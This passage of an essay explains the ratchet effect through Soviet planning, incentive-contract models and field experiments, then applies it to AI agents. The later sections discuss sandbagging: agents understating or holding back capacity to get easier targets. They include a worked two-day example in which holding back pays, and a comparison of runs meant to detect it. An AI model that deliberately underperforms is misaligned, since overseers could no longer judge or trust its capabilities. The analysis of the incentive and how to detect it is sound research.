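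A simpler approach is to penalise wrong answers and let the model abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests tell a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and abstaining earns 0. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model has more than a 75 percent chance of being right. As in Weitzman's rule, the ratio of reward to penalty determines how sure the forecaster should be.

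A bonus affects only whether directors reveal what they already believe about the factory. Training a model with a scoring rule may also improve its judgement of its own abilities. Writing the formula into an agent's instructions works only if the agent's behaviour responds to the promised reward.

### Forecasts that are wrong and forecasts that are deliberately low

So far, AI agents mostly overestimate what they can do, whereas Soviet directors understated it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut found that every model they tested overestimated its chances of success, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Jean Kaddour and colleagues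 found that some agents predicted success 77 percent of the time and achieved it 22 percent of the time.

Barkan and colleagues also let models decide whether to take on tasks when failure was costly. The models chose roughly rationally given their estimated chances of success, but they overestimated those chances and so decided poorly. A factory director who names 90 tonnes usually knows that the factory can make 110, but these agents seem not to know what they can do, which looks more like ignorance than concealment. The immediate danger for an overseer is that an agent accepts a job it can't finish, the error that γ penalises in the Soviet formula.

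A low forecast from an AI agent would be harder to interpret because it could have at least three causes. The agent may be miscalibrated, meaning its stated chances of success don't match how often it succeeds. It may be honestly cautious because shortfalls carry a heavy penalty, like the director who names 100 tonnes when the median is 110. Or it may be understating what it can do in order to get an easier target.

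Checking forecasts against results will catch the first, and the coefficients should explain the second. The check may miss the third, deliberate underperformance, which AI researchers call sandbagging. An agent that could clear 60 support requests but forecasts 40 and stops at 40 has a perfect forecasting record. Soviet planners saw the same behaviour in factories that reported 100 or 101 percent of an easy plan. The Soviet formula penalises this to some extent, since each request beyond 40 would still earn α, but a director or an agent with a strong enough reason to look weak would give up that bonus.

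An overseer can look for the third cause by comparing two groups of runs on the same tasks. In one group, the agent's forecast sets its target, and in the other, the target is fixed before the agent makes its forecast. A miscalibrated agent should be wrong by about the same amount in both groups. An agent that lowers its forecast only when the forecast sets the target is responding to the target, however well it forecasts in general.

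## How the ratchet effect works

The 1971 formula rewarded directors for revealing capacity this year, but planners could still use what they learned to raise next year's target. They usually set targets by taking what an enterprise had produced in the last period and adding an increment, which Russians called planning "from the achieved level". Economists call this practice the ratchet principle, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. The ratchet effect occurs when managers foresee the practice and hold back output.

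In *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (2014), Bhaskar traces discussion of the problem to Berliner's 1957 book on Soviet managers. Gregory and Harrison credit the émigré economist Igor Birman with describing the planners' rule in 1978.

### How consistently Soviet planners ratcheted

The rule suited planners who had unreliable data and little time. Last year's figure was already on file, and starting from it limited the bargaining. According to Gregory and Harrison, officials also set workers' piece-rate norms this way when they didn't set them "by eye".

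The clearest archival case is the distribution of motor vehicles, an input the state began to allocate in 1932. Planners could fill only 15 percent of orders that year, half in late 1934, and almost 90 percent in early 1937. Production had grown, but not enough to explain the change. Ministries and regions had learned that each allocation would start from the last one, so they stopped asking for much more. This practice preserved the first allocation, which had been more or less random. By the third quarter of 1933, three agencies with different aims were drawing up nearly identical distribution plans.

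Managers expected superiors to treat money in the same way. Gregory and Harrison observe that managers had little reason to look for financial savings that a superior could confiscate at any time.

There is less evidence for output targets. Superiors in the 1930s often raised plans partway through a quarter, but Markevich and Gregory report nothing from the files that shows these increases followed good results. Superiors also raised targets because someone above them wanted more metal. It is more telling that enterprises often compiled their full annual plan only after the fact, as a benchmark for later plans.

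Researchers disagreed about whether planners in the post-war decades raised targets in response to good performance. In 1980 the economist David Granick argued from Soviet data that they did not. Michael Keren replied in *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* (1982) that they did. He used East German figures, which showed that planners adjusted targets partly in response to performance, and claimed that Granick's own Soviet sources showed the same thing. Part of the dispute was over whether ministries changed the plan or only moved tonnage between their factories. Markevich and Gregory conclude only that targets approved by the cabinet were firmer than those set lower down, and that superiors sometimes changed even the cabinet-approved targets.

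It seems safe to conclude that planners usually started from past results when they set the next plan. It is much less certain what fraction of a good year's gains they added to the next target, and how regularly they did so. The size of the ratchet effect depends on that fraction.

### What an extra tonne is worth

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, worked out how a manager should respond to ratcheting. An enterprise that produces more earns more today but faces a higher target later. Weitzman modelled this trade-off over many periods, with an explicit rule for how the target changes and some randomness in the results. The main result comes from a simpler version without the randomness.

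Let *y* be output and *q* the target in a given year. The enterprise receives a bonus of *b* for each tonne above the target and loses *b* for each tonne below it. The planner then moves the target by a fraction λ of the gap:

$$B_t = b\,(y_t-q_t), \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t + \lambda\,(y_t-q_t).$$

Suppose the enterprise produces one extra tonne this year and then goes back to its usual output. It earns *b* now. Next year's target is higher by λ, the target after that by λ(1 − λ), then by λ(1 − λ)², and so on, because the planner gradually forgets the good year. Each increase costs the enterprise *b* per tonne. With a discount rate of *r*, a ruble due in *k* years is worth 1/(1 + *r*)ᵏ today, and the total loss is

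$$b\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-\lambda)^{k-1}}{(1+r)^k} = \frac{b\lambda}{r+\lambda}.$$

Subtracting this from *b* gives the true value of the extra tonne:

$$b-\frac{b\lambda}{r+\lambda} = \frac{b\,r}{r+\lambda}.$$

When *r* is 0.1, the extra tonne is worth half the bonus if λ is 0.1 and a fifth if λ is 0.4. The next table uses the second case, with a bonus of one ruble, or 100 kopecks.

| Year | Effect on the target, in tonnes | Effect on the bonus, in kopecks | Value today, in kopecks |
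|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | +100 | +100 |
| 2 | +0.40 | −40 | −36 |
| 3 | +0.24 | −24 | −20 |
| 4 | +0.14 | −14 | −11 |
| 5 | +0.09 | −9 | −6 |
| All later years | | | −7 |
| Total | | | +20 |

Planning from the achieved level, taken literally, means that λ is 1. All of this year's output becomes the base for next year, and the extra tonne is worth about 9 kopecks. The planner's yearly increment does not change this amount, because the planner adds it whatever the enterprise does.

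The effect on output depends on how quickly the work becomes harder as output rises. Suppose a mill can make 80 tonnes comfortably, and the director values the trouble of making the next tonne at 5 kopecks, the one after that at 10 kopecks, and so on. With a fixed target, the director stops at 100 tonnes, where the trouble of making the last tonne equals the bonus for it. The director stops at 90 tonnes if λ is 0.1 and at 84 if λ is 0.4.

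If the director finds a way to make one more tonne every year, the target gradually rises by a tonne too. With λ at 0.4, the director earns 100 kopecks from the improvement in the first year, 60 in the second, 36 in the third, and eventually almost nothing, but has to keep up the extra work every year. As before, that work is worth doing only if it costs less than 20 kopecks a year. This helps explain why Soviet enterprises were slow to adopt new technology, which Gregory and Harrison attribute partly to planning from the achieved level.

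The straight-line bonus is a simplification, since most Soviet schemes paid a large sum for reaching the target. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (Bain, Miller and colleagues, 1987) adds such a sum to the reward for exceeding the plan and finds that managers then hold back only under certain conditions. For example, a director whose mill can make 110 tonnes against a target of 100 can stop at 101 and still collect the bonus, but if the mill can make only 100, holding back means losing the bonus. A director who is bound to miss the target is tempted to miss it by a wide margin and start from a lower base next year.

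### Why a planner would ratchet at all

In this derivation the planner always applies the same λ, however the enterprise responds. Roland and Szafarz (1990) object that this is a crude way to model planners. They regard a plan as the planner's expectation of what an enterprise can do, and argue that a sensible planner would base that expectation on everything it knows, including that managers hold back.

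Freixas and colleagues had already built a model in which the planner sets the terms freely. A factory is either productive or unproductive, and only its director knows which. In each of two years, the planner announces a quota and a bonus for every tonne above it, and the director then decides how much to produce. The planner cannot commit in advance to the second year's terms, and will choose whatever seems best after seeing the first year's output.

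In this model, each payment to a factory has an extra cost to society, for instance because the taxes that fund it harm the economy, so the planner would like to pay each factory just enough to cover its costs. The planner can't do this for both types without knowing which is which, because terms that cover an unproductive factory's costs leave a productive one with a surplus.

In this example, making *y* tonnes costs a productive factory *y*²/200 rubles and an unproductive one *y*²/120. The factory has a one in four chance of being unproductive. A tonne is worth 1.5 rubles, each ruble paid to a factory has an extra social cost of half a ruble, and everyone values a ruble next year at 0.9 rubles now. If there were only one year, the planner would do best to pay 0.9 rubles for each tonne above a quota of 27.

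| | Productive factory | Unproductive factory |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 90 tonnes | 54 tonnes |
| Payment | 56.7 rubles | 24.3 rubles |
| Cost | 40.5 rubles | 24.3 rubles |
| Surplus | 16.2 rubles | 0 |

Suppose the planner offers these terms in the first of two years. If the factory makes 90 tonnes, the planner knows that it is productive. In the second year, the planner's best terms for such a factory are 1 ruble for each tonne above 50. The factory then makes 100 tonnes, receives 50 rubles and spends 50, so it has no surplus left. The quota has risen from 27 tonnes to 50 because of one good year. The planner raised it by using what it had learned, not out of malice or by a rule of thumb, and the state is better off that year as a result.

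The director of a productive factory can anticipate this and make only 54 tonnes in the first year, so that the factory passes as unproductive. The factory then receives 24.3 rubles and spends 14.6, leaving a surplus of 9.7 rubles, which is 6.5 less than it would earn by working normally. But because the planner has learned nothing, the same terms are offered again, and the factory earns a surplus of 16.2 rubles in the second year, worth 14.6 now. The total surplus over the two years is therefore worth 24.3 rubles, compared with 16.2 if the factory had been honest.

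### The price of the truth

The planner can make it more expensive for a productive factory to pose as an unproductive one by raising the first year's bonus per tonne, because the factory then loses more money on each tonne it holds back. At a bonus of *b* rubles per tonne, the pretence costs the factory 8*b*² rubles. Each time the planner changes the bonus, it also adjusts the quota so that an unproductive factory just breaks even.

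| Bonus per tonne in year 1 | Surplus lost by copying | Value now of easy terms in year 2 | What the productive factory does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.5 | 14.6 | Copies |
| 1.25 | 12.5 | 14.6 | Copies |
| 1.40 | 15.7 | 15.7 | Sometimes copies |
| 1.50 | 18.0 | 18.0 | Works normally |

Economists say the two types "pool" when they produce the same amount and "separate" when they produce different amounts. Here they pool if the first bonus is at most 1.35 rubles and separate if it is at least 1.50 rubles.

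Between these figures, the productive factory copies the unproductive one with some probability. At 1.40 rubles, it works normally about 77 percent of the time. Neither extreme would be stable. If productive factories always worked normally, the planner would conclude from low output that a factory was unproductive and set very easy terms for the second year, so a productive factory would gain by copying. If they always copied, the planner would learn nothing from low output and would set less generous terms, so a productive factory would gain by working normally.

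The easy terms in the table vary for the same reason. A planner who is certain that a factory is unproductive offers 1 ruble a tonne. On those terms, a productive factory pretending to be unproductive would get a surplus of 20 rubles, or 18 at today's value. A planner who thinks the factory is probably productive offers 0.9 rubles a tonne, because a lower bonus leaves a productive factory with a smaller surplus.

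In this example, the planner does worse by paying 1.50 rubles to get the truth than by accepting the pretence. At 1.50 rubles, each factory makes far more in the first year than the value of its output justifies, and the productive one keeps a surplus of 45 rubles. The net benefit over two years, which is the value of the output less the cost of producing it and the social cost of the payments, is 94.5 rubles. If the planner instead accepts the pretence and chooses the best terms for factories that behave alike, which are 1.25 rubles for each tonne above 37.5, both types make 75 tonnes in the first year and the net benefit is 110.9 rubles.

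The bonus is higher than the one-year figure of 0.9 even though it doesn't reveal whether a factory is productive. A productive factory will copy the unproductive one's output regardless, so the planner uses a higher bonus to raise that output. Freixas and colleagues prove more generally that the best first-year bonus is at least as high as the best one-year bonus, provided that copying costs the productive factory more as the bonus rises.

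They also found a harsher option, in which the planner offers first-year terms so poor that an unproductive factory stands idle. To pass as unproductive, a productive factory would have to stand idle too, and it would lose more that way than by working slowly. In the example, the planner can do this by paying 1 ruble for each tonne above 32. The net benefit is about 110.3 rubles, slightly less than from letting everyone pretend. With other numbers, the harsher option is the best choice, even where a planner with only one year to consider would keep both types working.

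A planner who could make a binding promise would do better than any of these. If the planner offered the one-year terms for both years and kept to them, a productive factory would have no reason to hide its productivity. It would make 90 tonnes each year, and the net benefit would be 115.4 rubles. To keep the promise, the planner would have to pay a surplus in the second year despite knowing that it was unnecessary.

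Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners rarely make such promises. Nobody can force a planner to keep one, and a successor may not feel bound by it. Drawing up terms for years ahead takes a lot of work when there are many enterprises. A planner making a full promise would also have to specify in advance how the terms should respond to new information about the factory or the value of its output. Evidence from the Soviet archives fits the first reason best. Markevich and Gregory found no general law of planning that carried over from one year to the next. Each year the authorities issued new instructions for preparing the plan, which set off another round of bargaining.

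### Many types, and the option to leave

A model with only two types of factory understates how hard it is to get the truth by paying for it. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, let efficiency take any value within a range. In their model, a government regulator pays a firm to do a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees what the project cost, but not how efficient the firm is or how hard its manager tried to keep costs down. They prove that no first-period scheme, however generous, can get every type of firm to reveal its efficiency.

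The factories above show why. Suppose the productive factory, which makes 100 tonnes with a bonus of 1 ruble, considers copying one that is only slightly less productive. The last column gives the first-year bonus that would make the productive factory reveal how productive it is.

| Output of the factory it copies | Surplus lost in year 1 | Value now of being believed | Bonus needed for the truth |
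|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tonnes | 8.00 | 18.00 | 1.5 |
| 90 tonnes | 0.50 | 4.50 | 3.0 |
| 99 tonnes | 0.005 | 0.45 | 9.5 |

A firm that copies a slightly less efficient one gets an easier target next year, but loses some surplus now by producing less than its ideal amount. As the efficiency gap between the two firms narrows, the gain shrinks in proportion to the gap and the loss shrinks with its square, so the gain is larger when the gap is small enough. When efficiency varies continuously, every firm has a neighbour close enough to be worth copying.

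The planner might try paying the factory to reveal how productive it is. If the productive factory would lose 0.45 rubles next year by revealing itself, the planner could add 0.45 rubles to the payment for making 100 tonnes. But a less productive factory, whose best output is 99 tonnes, would lose only about 0.005 rubles by making 100. It could collect the extra 0.45 rubles and then leave when the planner, mistaking it for the more productive type, sets harder terms. Any reward large enough to compensate the more productive type for next year's loss will also attract a less productive type that doesn't intend to stay.

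Firms instead gather at a few common cost levels. If effort becomes more burdensome at a steady rate α, and a ruble next period is worth δ rubles now, firms can sort themselves into ordered groups only if the groups' cost levels are at least δ/α apart. Smaller differences in efficiency stay hidden. Laffont and Tirole show that a regulator who is already fairly sure of a firm's efficiency can do little better than set one cost target for everyone. Any improvement would require either almost all firms at one level or a very intricate scheme in which firms alternate endlessly between two levels as efficiency rises from one firm to the next.

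The ratchet effect need not reduce total effort, but it does harm through how that effort is divided among firms. When all firms face the same cost target, efficient firms reach it easily while inefficient ones have to work hard, some of them harder than they would if the regulator had full information. In one special case, average effort in the first period is exactly what it would have been without a second period, because the regulator foresees that efficient firms will make little effort and sets a target that makes the others work more.

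This argument fits a contractor or a regulated company better than a Soviet director, who could not decline next year's plan. A director who won a generous reward by pretending to run a better factory would then have to meet the higher targets that followed. The planner might therefore have found it easier to use rewards to get honest reports from directors than Laffont and Tirole's regulator does from firms. But directors did change posts, and one who expected to move soon was in much the same position as a firm that could leave.

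### When nobody knows how hard the job is

These models assume that the agent knows its own capacity from the start, but often it doesn't. When a factory installs a new machine, neither workers nor managers can be sure how much it will produce. Bhaskar studies this case, in which both sides begin with the same beliefs about whether a job is easy or hard and learn from the results, but only the worker knows how much effort went into them.

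Suppose the machine is equally likely to be easy or hard to run. On an easy machine, a month's work succeeds 80 percent of the time if the worker tries and 50 percent if not. On a hard one, the figures are 50 and 20 percent. The employer expects the worker to try, but the worker slacks.

| Result | Employer's belief that the machine is easy | Worker's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 62% | 71% |
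| Failure | 29% | 38% |

Whether the work succeeds or fails, a worker who slacks ends up more optimistic than the employer, because the worker knows that a failure was partly due to slacking and that a success took little effort. The employer then offers terms that would be barely acceptable if its own more pessimistic view were right, so the worker gains a surplus. The worker had no private information at first and created it by slacking.

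Paying more for good results can prevent slacking, but it also encourages overwork. Suppose the employer wants six hours of effort a day, the worker would need 10 rubles to make up for the trouble of an additional hour at that point, and an hour of slacking brings a future gain worth 3 rubles. To prevent slacking, the job has to pay at least 13 rubles for the sixth hour. At that rate, a seventh hour also earns 13 rubles for little more than 10 rubles' worth of trouble, so the worker puts it in. Working too hard makes the machine look easier than it is and should bring worse terms later, but by then the worker can quit, so overwork brings no loss to match the future gain from slacking. Bhaskar proves that no pay scheme for the first period can then produce an intermediate level of effort, which leaves the employer with only the minimum or the maximum.

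Bhaskar makes clear that the exact result disappears if both sides can sign a binding contract for both periods, or if the worker's other opportunities are uncertain and private, so that a slightly worse offer makes quitting only slightly more likely. If the employer can't impose losses on the worker, so that the worker always earns some surplus, the prospect of a second period can even strengthen the incentive to work. In related work, Bhaskar and George Mailath found that the cost of preventing slacking grows at least in proportion to the length of the relationship, until steady hard work is no longer worth paying for.

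### Five conditions

The ratchet effect needs five conditions. If one of them fails, the effect disappears or becomes much weaker.

1. The agent has private information about its capacity or its conduct. A planner who could see that a factory was productive would set demanding terms from the first year, and holding back would achieve nothing. The information need not exist at the start, since Bhaskar's worker acquires it by slacking.

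2. Later targets respond to results. If λ is zero in Weitzman's model, an extra tonne is worth the full bonus. Rising targets alone don't satisfy this condition. A factory whose plan goes up every year, whatever it produces, has no reason to produce less.

3. Later periods affect what the agent does now. If a director has one chance in four of moving to another post each year, the successor inherits some of the harder targets. With *r* at 0.1 and λ at 0.4, an extra tonne is then worth 54 percent of the bonus to the director instead of 20 percent. In the two-factory example, the ordinary one-year terms would reveal the truth if the productive factory's director valued a ruble next year at less than about 32 kopecks.

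4. The planner has not committed itself to leave the agent's good results out of later targets. It has to be this particular commitment. A planner who is firmly committed to Weitzman's formula, with λ at 0.4, is perfectly predictable and still gets the ratchet effect. Promising a fixed target, or the same terms in both years, removes it.

5. Harder targets cost the agent something. Usually they mean more work or a smaller bonus, as for the efficient typist mentioned by Freixas and colleagues, who is soon overloaded. But a target can rise without becoming harder to reach, and *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that targets went up after good performance while the people facing them thought them easier. An agent may also gain more from looking capable than it loses from the next target. Laffont and Tirole contrast their firm with the worker in a model by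 Bengt Holmström, whose pay depends on what competing employers think of the worker's talent. Laffont and Tirole's firm may try to look inefficient, while Holmström's worker tries to look as able as possible.

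## How large the ratchet effect is when measured

Measuring the ratchet effect requires an estimate of what people would have produced if good results had not led to harder targets. Soviet records rarely provide one, because planners raised targets after good results almost everywhere, leaving no similar factories for comparison. The best measurements come from companies, schools and laboratory experiments elsewhere, and range from almost no loss of output to a loss of a third or more.

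### A new goal formula for salespeople in Chile

CCU, the largest drinks company in Chile, employs 600 to 630 salespeople, and about half of their pay depends on how their sales compare with monthly goals. Until August 2016, supervisors of the beer and soft-drink teams in the big cities set those goals as they saw fit. The company then moved these teams, roughly half of the salesforce, into a central division that calculated each person's goal for a product from that person's own past sales *s*:

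$$\text{goal}_t = 0.25\,s_{t-1}+0.15\,s_{t-2}+0.10\,s_{t-3}+0.50\,s_{t-12}.$$

Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, used 2015 data to estimate how much each supervisor raised salespeople's goals after higher sales. Under the average supervisor, a salesperson who sold an extra 100 pesos' worth of drinks faced a goal about 62 pesos higher the next month, and 90 percent of the estimates for individual supervisors were between 11 and 100 pesos. The formula added only 25 pesos to the next month's goal. Switching to it weakened the immediate ratchet for most salespeople but strengthened it for those whose supervisors had raised goals by less than that.

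Average sales in the transferred teams rose by almost 10 percent after the change. The merger also changed other things, such as logistics and the salespeople's tasks, so the rise alone doesn't show that ratcheting had held sales back. Bojilov and colleagues therefore compared salespeople within the transferred teams. Suppose sales rise from 100 to 120 among those whose supervisors had ratcheted heavily, and from 100 to 110 among those whose supervisors had ratcheted lightly. Anything that affected both groups equally cancels out, and the remaining difference of 10 reflects the first group's greater relief from ratcheting. This holds only if the two groups' sales would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

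Several checks support this finding. The same calculation found no effect in the other half of the salesforce, which had worked under the formula all along. Salespeople often changed supervisors, but their sales did not seem to be the reason. The results also held after accounting for supervisors' survey answers about the difficulties of the merger.

Sales rose by about 19 percent more for each standard deviation of ratcheting that salespeople had faced before the change. One standard deviation is a difference of about 33 pesos in the next month's goal for every extra 100 pesos sold. The evidence from salespeople who moved between strict and lenient supervisors before the merger is weaker. Their sales should have changed by a similar amount, but the estimated effect was only a third to a half as large and could have been due to chance.

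Extending the main estimate down to zero ratcheting gives the total loss. On the study's logarithmic scale, full ratcheting lowers sales by 0.50 to 0.56, so the average level of about 0.6 lowers them by 0.30 to 0.33. Abolishing ratcheting would therefore raise sales by 34 to 39 percent. Bojilov and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because the company would have to promise never to use past sales to set goals, which they consider unrealistic. For every extra 100 pesos sold, the formula raised the goals of the next three months by 25, 15 and 10 pesos, and the goal a year later by 50. These increases add up to the full 100 pesos, so the formula delayed much of the ratchet without removing it.

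A little ratcheting did disproportionate harm. Bojilov and colleagues divided supervisors into quarters by how much they ratcheted. The estimated gap in sales was 69 percent between the lowest quarter and the second, 28 percent between the second and the third, and 8 percent between the third and the highest. The paper leaves the cause to future research, but Weitzman's formula predicts a similar pattern, since the first small increase in λ does the most harm.

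The exact sizes of the gaps are doubtful. The first gap alone is larger than the 39 percent that the straight-line estimate gives for abolishing ratcheting altogether. In a simpler version of the analysis, the third quarter did no worse than the second, and the highest quarter did much worse than either. But the first gap was the largest in both versions.

Daily records from 2017 to 2019, when everyone worked under the formula, show salespeople slowing down as they approached their goals.

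| Month's sales so far, as a share of the goal | Daily sales, compared with days when the share was below 80% |
|---|---|
| 80–90% | −8.3% |
| 90–100% | −11.8% |
| 100–110% | −18.1% |
| 110–120% | −23.4% |
| Over 120% | −27.0% |

The comparison allows for the day of the month and for differences between salespeople. Ratcheting may still not explain all of the slowdown, because commission stopped rising at 125 percent of the goal, and customers who had already stocked up needed less. But the salespeople blamed the goals, and in a 2017 document their union's leaders called the company's way of setting them a brake on sales.

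An earlier field experiment at the company, by Brahm and Poblete (2018), also points to ratcheting. The researchers raised the goal for one type of product and lowered it for another. Salespeople whose supervisors did not ratchet sold more of the product with the lower goal, since it now paid better. Those whose supervisors ratcheted heavily sold less of it, presumably because beating an easy goal by a wide margin would have led to a much harder one.

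### Targets that rise and become easier

Many firms raise targets after good performance. That alone doesn't prove a ratchet effect, because a good year is also evidence that the next one will be good. Suppose a division head expects a profit of 105 against a target of 100. A new product sells well and the division makes 120. The division head now expects 130 next year, and the company raises the target to 115. The target has risen by 15, but the margin by which the division head expects to beat it has grown from 5 to 15. Someone who looked only at the target would wrongly conclude that the company had punished the division for its success.

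*The Ratchet Effect*, the survey study of executives and senior managers, uses a model to show that earlier tests could make this kind of mistake. It proposes testing instead whether managers find their next target harder after performing well. Managers in its surveys found their targets easier after a good year, so the study rejects the ratchet effect for this group. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, and where successful managers knew more than their superiors about future performance. For example, a manager who privately expects 130 would find a target of 115 easy.

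This doesn't contradict the Chilean result, which rests on what people sold and not only on how their goals moved. Senior managers' results may also reflect lasting changes in the business more than a salesperson's monthly results do. The surveys leave some room for doubt, because managers may simply feel more confident after a good year. A manager could also find the next target easier overall and still know that one more sale this year would have made it harder. The ratchet effect depends on whether the manager chooses to make that extra sale.

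### How long the later target lasts, and who else is holding back

In theory, the longer people expect to work under terms that depend on their current output, the more they should hold back now. Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, tested this at a tree-planting firm that normally inspected each block of land and then fixed a rate per tree. On two blocks, the manager told planters there had been no time to inspect. They would start at 16 cents a tree, and if they planted less in the first few days than they had on a similar block, the firm would raise the rate, including for trees already planted. The manager had in fact chosen equally difficult blocks, and the planters did not know they were in an experiment.

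After allowing for the weather, output across the two blocks was 19 percent lower on the trial days. It fell by 15 percent on the smaller block, which would take about five days to plant. On the larger block, which would take ten, raw output fell by 32 percent, from 1,821 trees a day to 1,245, though the study gives the fall as 30 percent in its introduction and 40 percent in its results. The difference between the blocks is less certain than the fact that planters held back, because the crews had only 15 and 8 planters and the weather was colder and wetter during the trial on the larger block.

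The firm then raised the rate to 20 cents. Planters on the larger block sped up, but still planted fewer trees than they originally had at 16 cents. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that the planters may not have wanted to reveal that they had been holding back.

Schools offer a similar test on a larger scale. Some accountability schemes pay a school a bonus if its pupils improve enough on their earlier scores, so a high score this year makes next year's target harder. The harder target affects the school only if the pupils are still there, so a school that continues to grade eight has a reason to hold down its fifth-graders' scores that a school ending at grade five lacks. Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, compared schools that differ in this way and found less distortion where the school had less time left with its pupils. Most of the distortion came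 from changes in effort, and less came from moving teachers between classes.

When a target covers a whole group, holding back also requires cooperation. In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016), Cardella and Depew paid students 20 cents for each charity mailing they put together in a ten-minute round. In some sessions, a student who made more than 29 was paid only 10 cents per mailing in the second round. A student who could make 35 mailings in the first round and 45 in the second would earn $11.50 by working as fast as possible in both, and $14.80 by stopping at 29 in the first. In other sessions, the rate dropped for all seven students in the room if four or more of them went over 29.

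| Condition | Average number made in the first round | Share of students who made 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate in both rounds | 34.6 | 24% |
| Rate depends on own output | 29.4 | 71% |
| Rate depends on the group's output | 33.5 | 29% |
| Same, after three minutes' discussion | 31.7 | 53% |

When the rate depended on their own output, students made 15 percent fewer mailings. When it depended on the group's output, the effect almost disappeared, because each student could hope that enough others would hold back. A short conversation among the students restored much of the effect, even though they worked behind screens and could not check who had kept to an agreement. The planters worked together every day and had plenty of chances to talk. Cardella and Depew also found that students who held back were less productive later, probably because they had practised less.

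These students knew the exact limit and penalty, which real workers usually have to guess. Cooper and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems*, set a harder problem, closer to the two-factory model, in which a productive firm poses as an unproductive one. Chinese students, and Chinese managers with experience of real planners, played the firms and planners. Productive firms learned to hold back, but only gradually and never completely. Raising the stakes fivefold led to more strategic play early on.

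### Schemes that workers cannot see through

A warehouse experiment found almost no ratchet effect, apparently because most workers did not notice that they had a reason to hold back. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) describes how the researchers persuaded a firm to assign 1,294 new workers at random to two versions of its bonus scheme. The bonus depended on a worker's speed relative to target rates, which differed across 75 areas of the warehouse. In one version, a worker's speed in weeks four to six would count for half of the worker's own target rates in weeks seven to nine. In the other, speed in those weeks had no effect on later targets.

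Workers whose speed counted were only 0.1 percent slower, and the margin of error ruled out a drop of more than about 1.2 percent. Based on how strongly the firm's workers had responded to an ordinary bonus, Abeler and colleagues calculate that fully rational workers would have slowed down by at least 5.5 percent. A second trial, with 1,447 workers, lasted ten months and gave them more time to learn, but the slowdown was still only about 1 percent.

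To rule out fear of dismissal and loyalty to the firm as possible reasons workers had not slowed down, Abeler and colleagues gave 430 of them an online task in which they clicked a button for money. A complicated version worked much like the warehouse scheme. Clicking faster in one round raised the next round's target, but the instructions did not spell out what this would cost, and a random number also affected the target. A simple version subtracted the first round's earnings from the second's. In the rounds where holding back paid, workers averaged 440 clicks in the complicated version and 337 in the simple one. When asked for the best strategy, 19 percent of workers in the complicated version mentioned a reason to hold back, compared with 44 percent in the simple one.

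Workers who did well on a short test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers also held back more. Workers who held back online had also held back about 6 percent more in the warehouse. So the ratchet effect was present among workers who understood the scheme, but it didn't show up in the average.

The Chilean salespeople responded much more strongly than the warehouse workers, and Bojilov and colleagues found no difference between those with and without higher education. They point out that the salespeople had had years to learn how their goals worked, while many of the warehouse workers were new. The salespeople also had a simpler problem, with a few monthly goals instead of rates for dozens of areas, and their union discussed the matter openly. If complexity kept the warehouse workers from holding back, AI agents that reason better may hold back more under the same scheme, provided later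 targets affect what they do now.

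## Whether AI agents hold back to avoid higher demands

Leading language models could probably understand a bonus scheme that confused most of the warehouse workers. But understanding a ratchet gives an agent a reason to hold back only if the other conditions for the ratchet effect also hold. Two of the five conditions hold for almost every AI agent. The overseer can't see exactly what the agent can do, and nothing stops the overseer from using a good result to set a harder task.

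An overseer might keep a promise not to raise its demands in order to protect its reputation. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) shows that a principal who deals with many agents has more reason to keep such a promise, because exploiting agents that have revealed their capacity stops later agents from revealing theirs. But this works only if agents find out how the principal treated the others, and a new copy of a model usually starts a job without information about how the previous job ended.

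The remaining conditions are that later targets respond to results, that later periods affect what the agent does now, and that harder targets leave it worse off. Whether they hold depends on how the overseer trains and uses the agent.

### An agent with two days of work

Suppose an agent can clear 60 support requests a day with full effort and 50 with partial effort. Each day it gains one point for each request above the target and loses one point for each request below it. It also loses 4 points for the extra computing on any day it uses full effort. Today's target is 40, and tomorrow's will be the number of requests the agent clears today. There is no third day, so full effort is the better choice tomorrow whichever target the agent faces.

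| Effort today | Score today | Score tomorrow | Total if tomorrow has no weight | Total if tomorrow has a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 16 | −4 | 16 | 12.4 |
| Partial | 10 | 6 | 10 | 15.4 |

Compared with holding back, full effort gains the agent 6 points today and loses it 10 tomorrow. An agent that gives tomorrow no weight therefore does better by working fully, and holding back becomes the better choice only when tomorrow counts for more than 0.6 as much as today. At a weight of 0.9, holding back gains the agent 3 points.

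### When training scores each task separately

Training by reward usually gives no weight to later tasks. Developers divide training into episodes that are scored separately, and an episode is typically one attempt at one task. In the methods commonly used for language models, the algorithm compares an attempt only with other attempts at the same task.

If each day in the example is a separate episode, attempts with full effort score 16 on the first day and attempts with partial effort score 10, so training strengthens full effort. On the second day the target has risen to 60, and full effort scores only −4. But the algorithm compares this with the −10 that partial effort scores against the same target, so it strengthens full effort again. Because the lower scores on the second day never count against what the model did on the first, tasks can keep getting harder without creating pressure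 to hold back.

The harder target does not weaken the incentive for full effort, because full effort scores 6 points more than partial effort on both days. The situation resembles a factory where a new director takes over every quarter and receives a bonus for that quarter alone.

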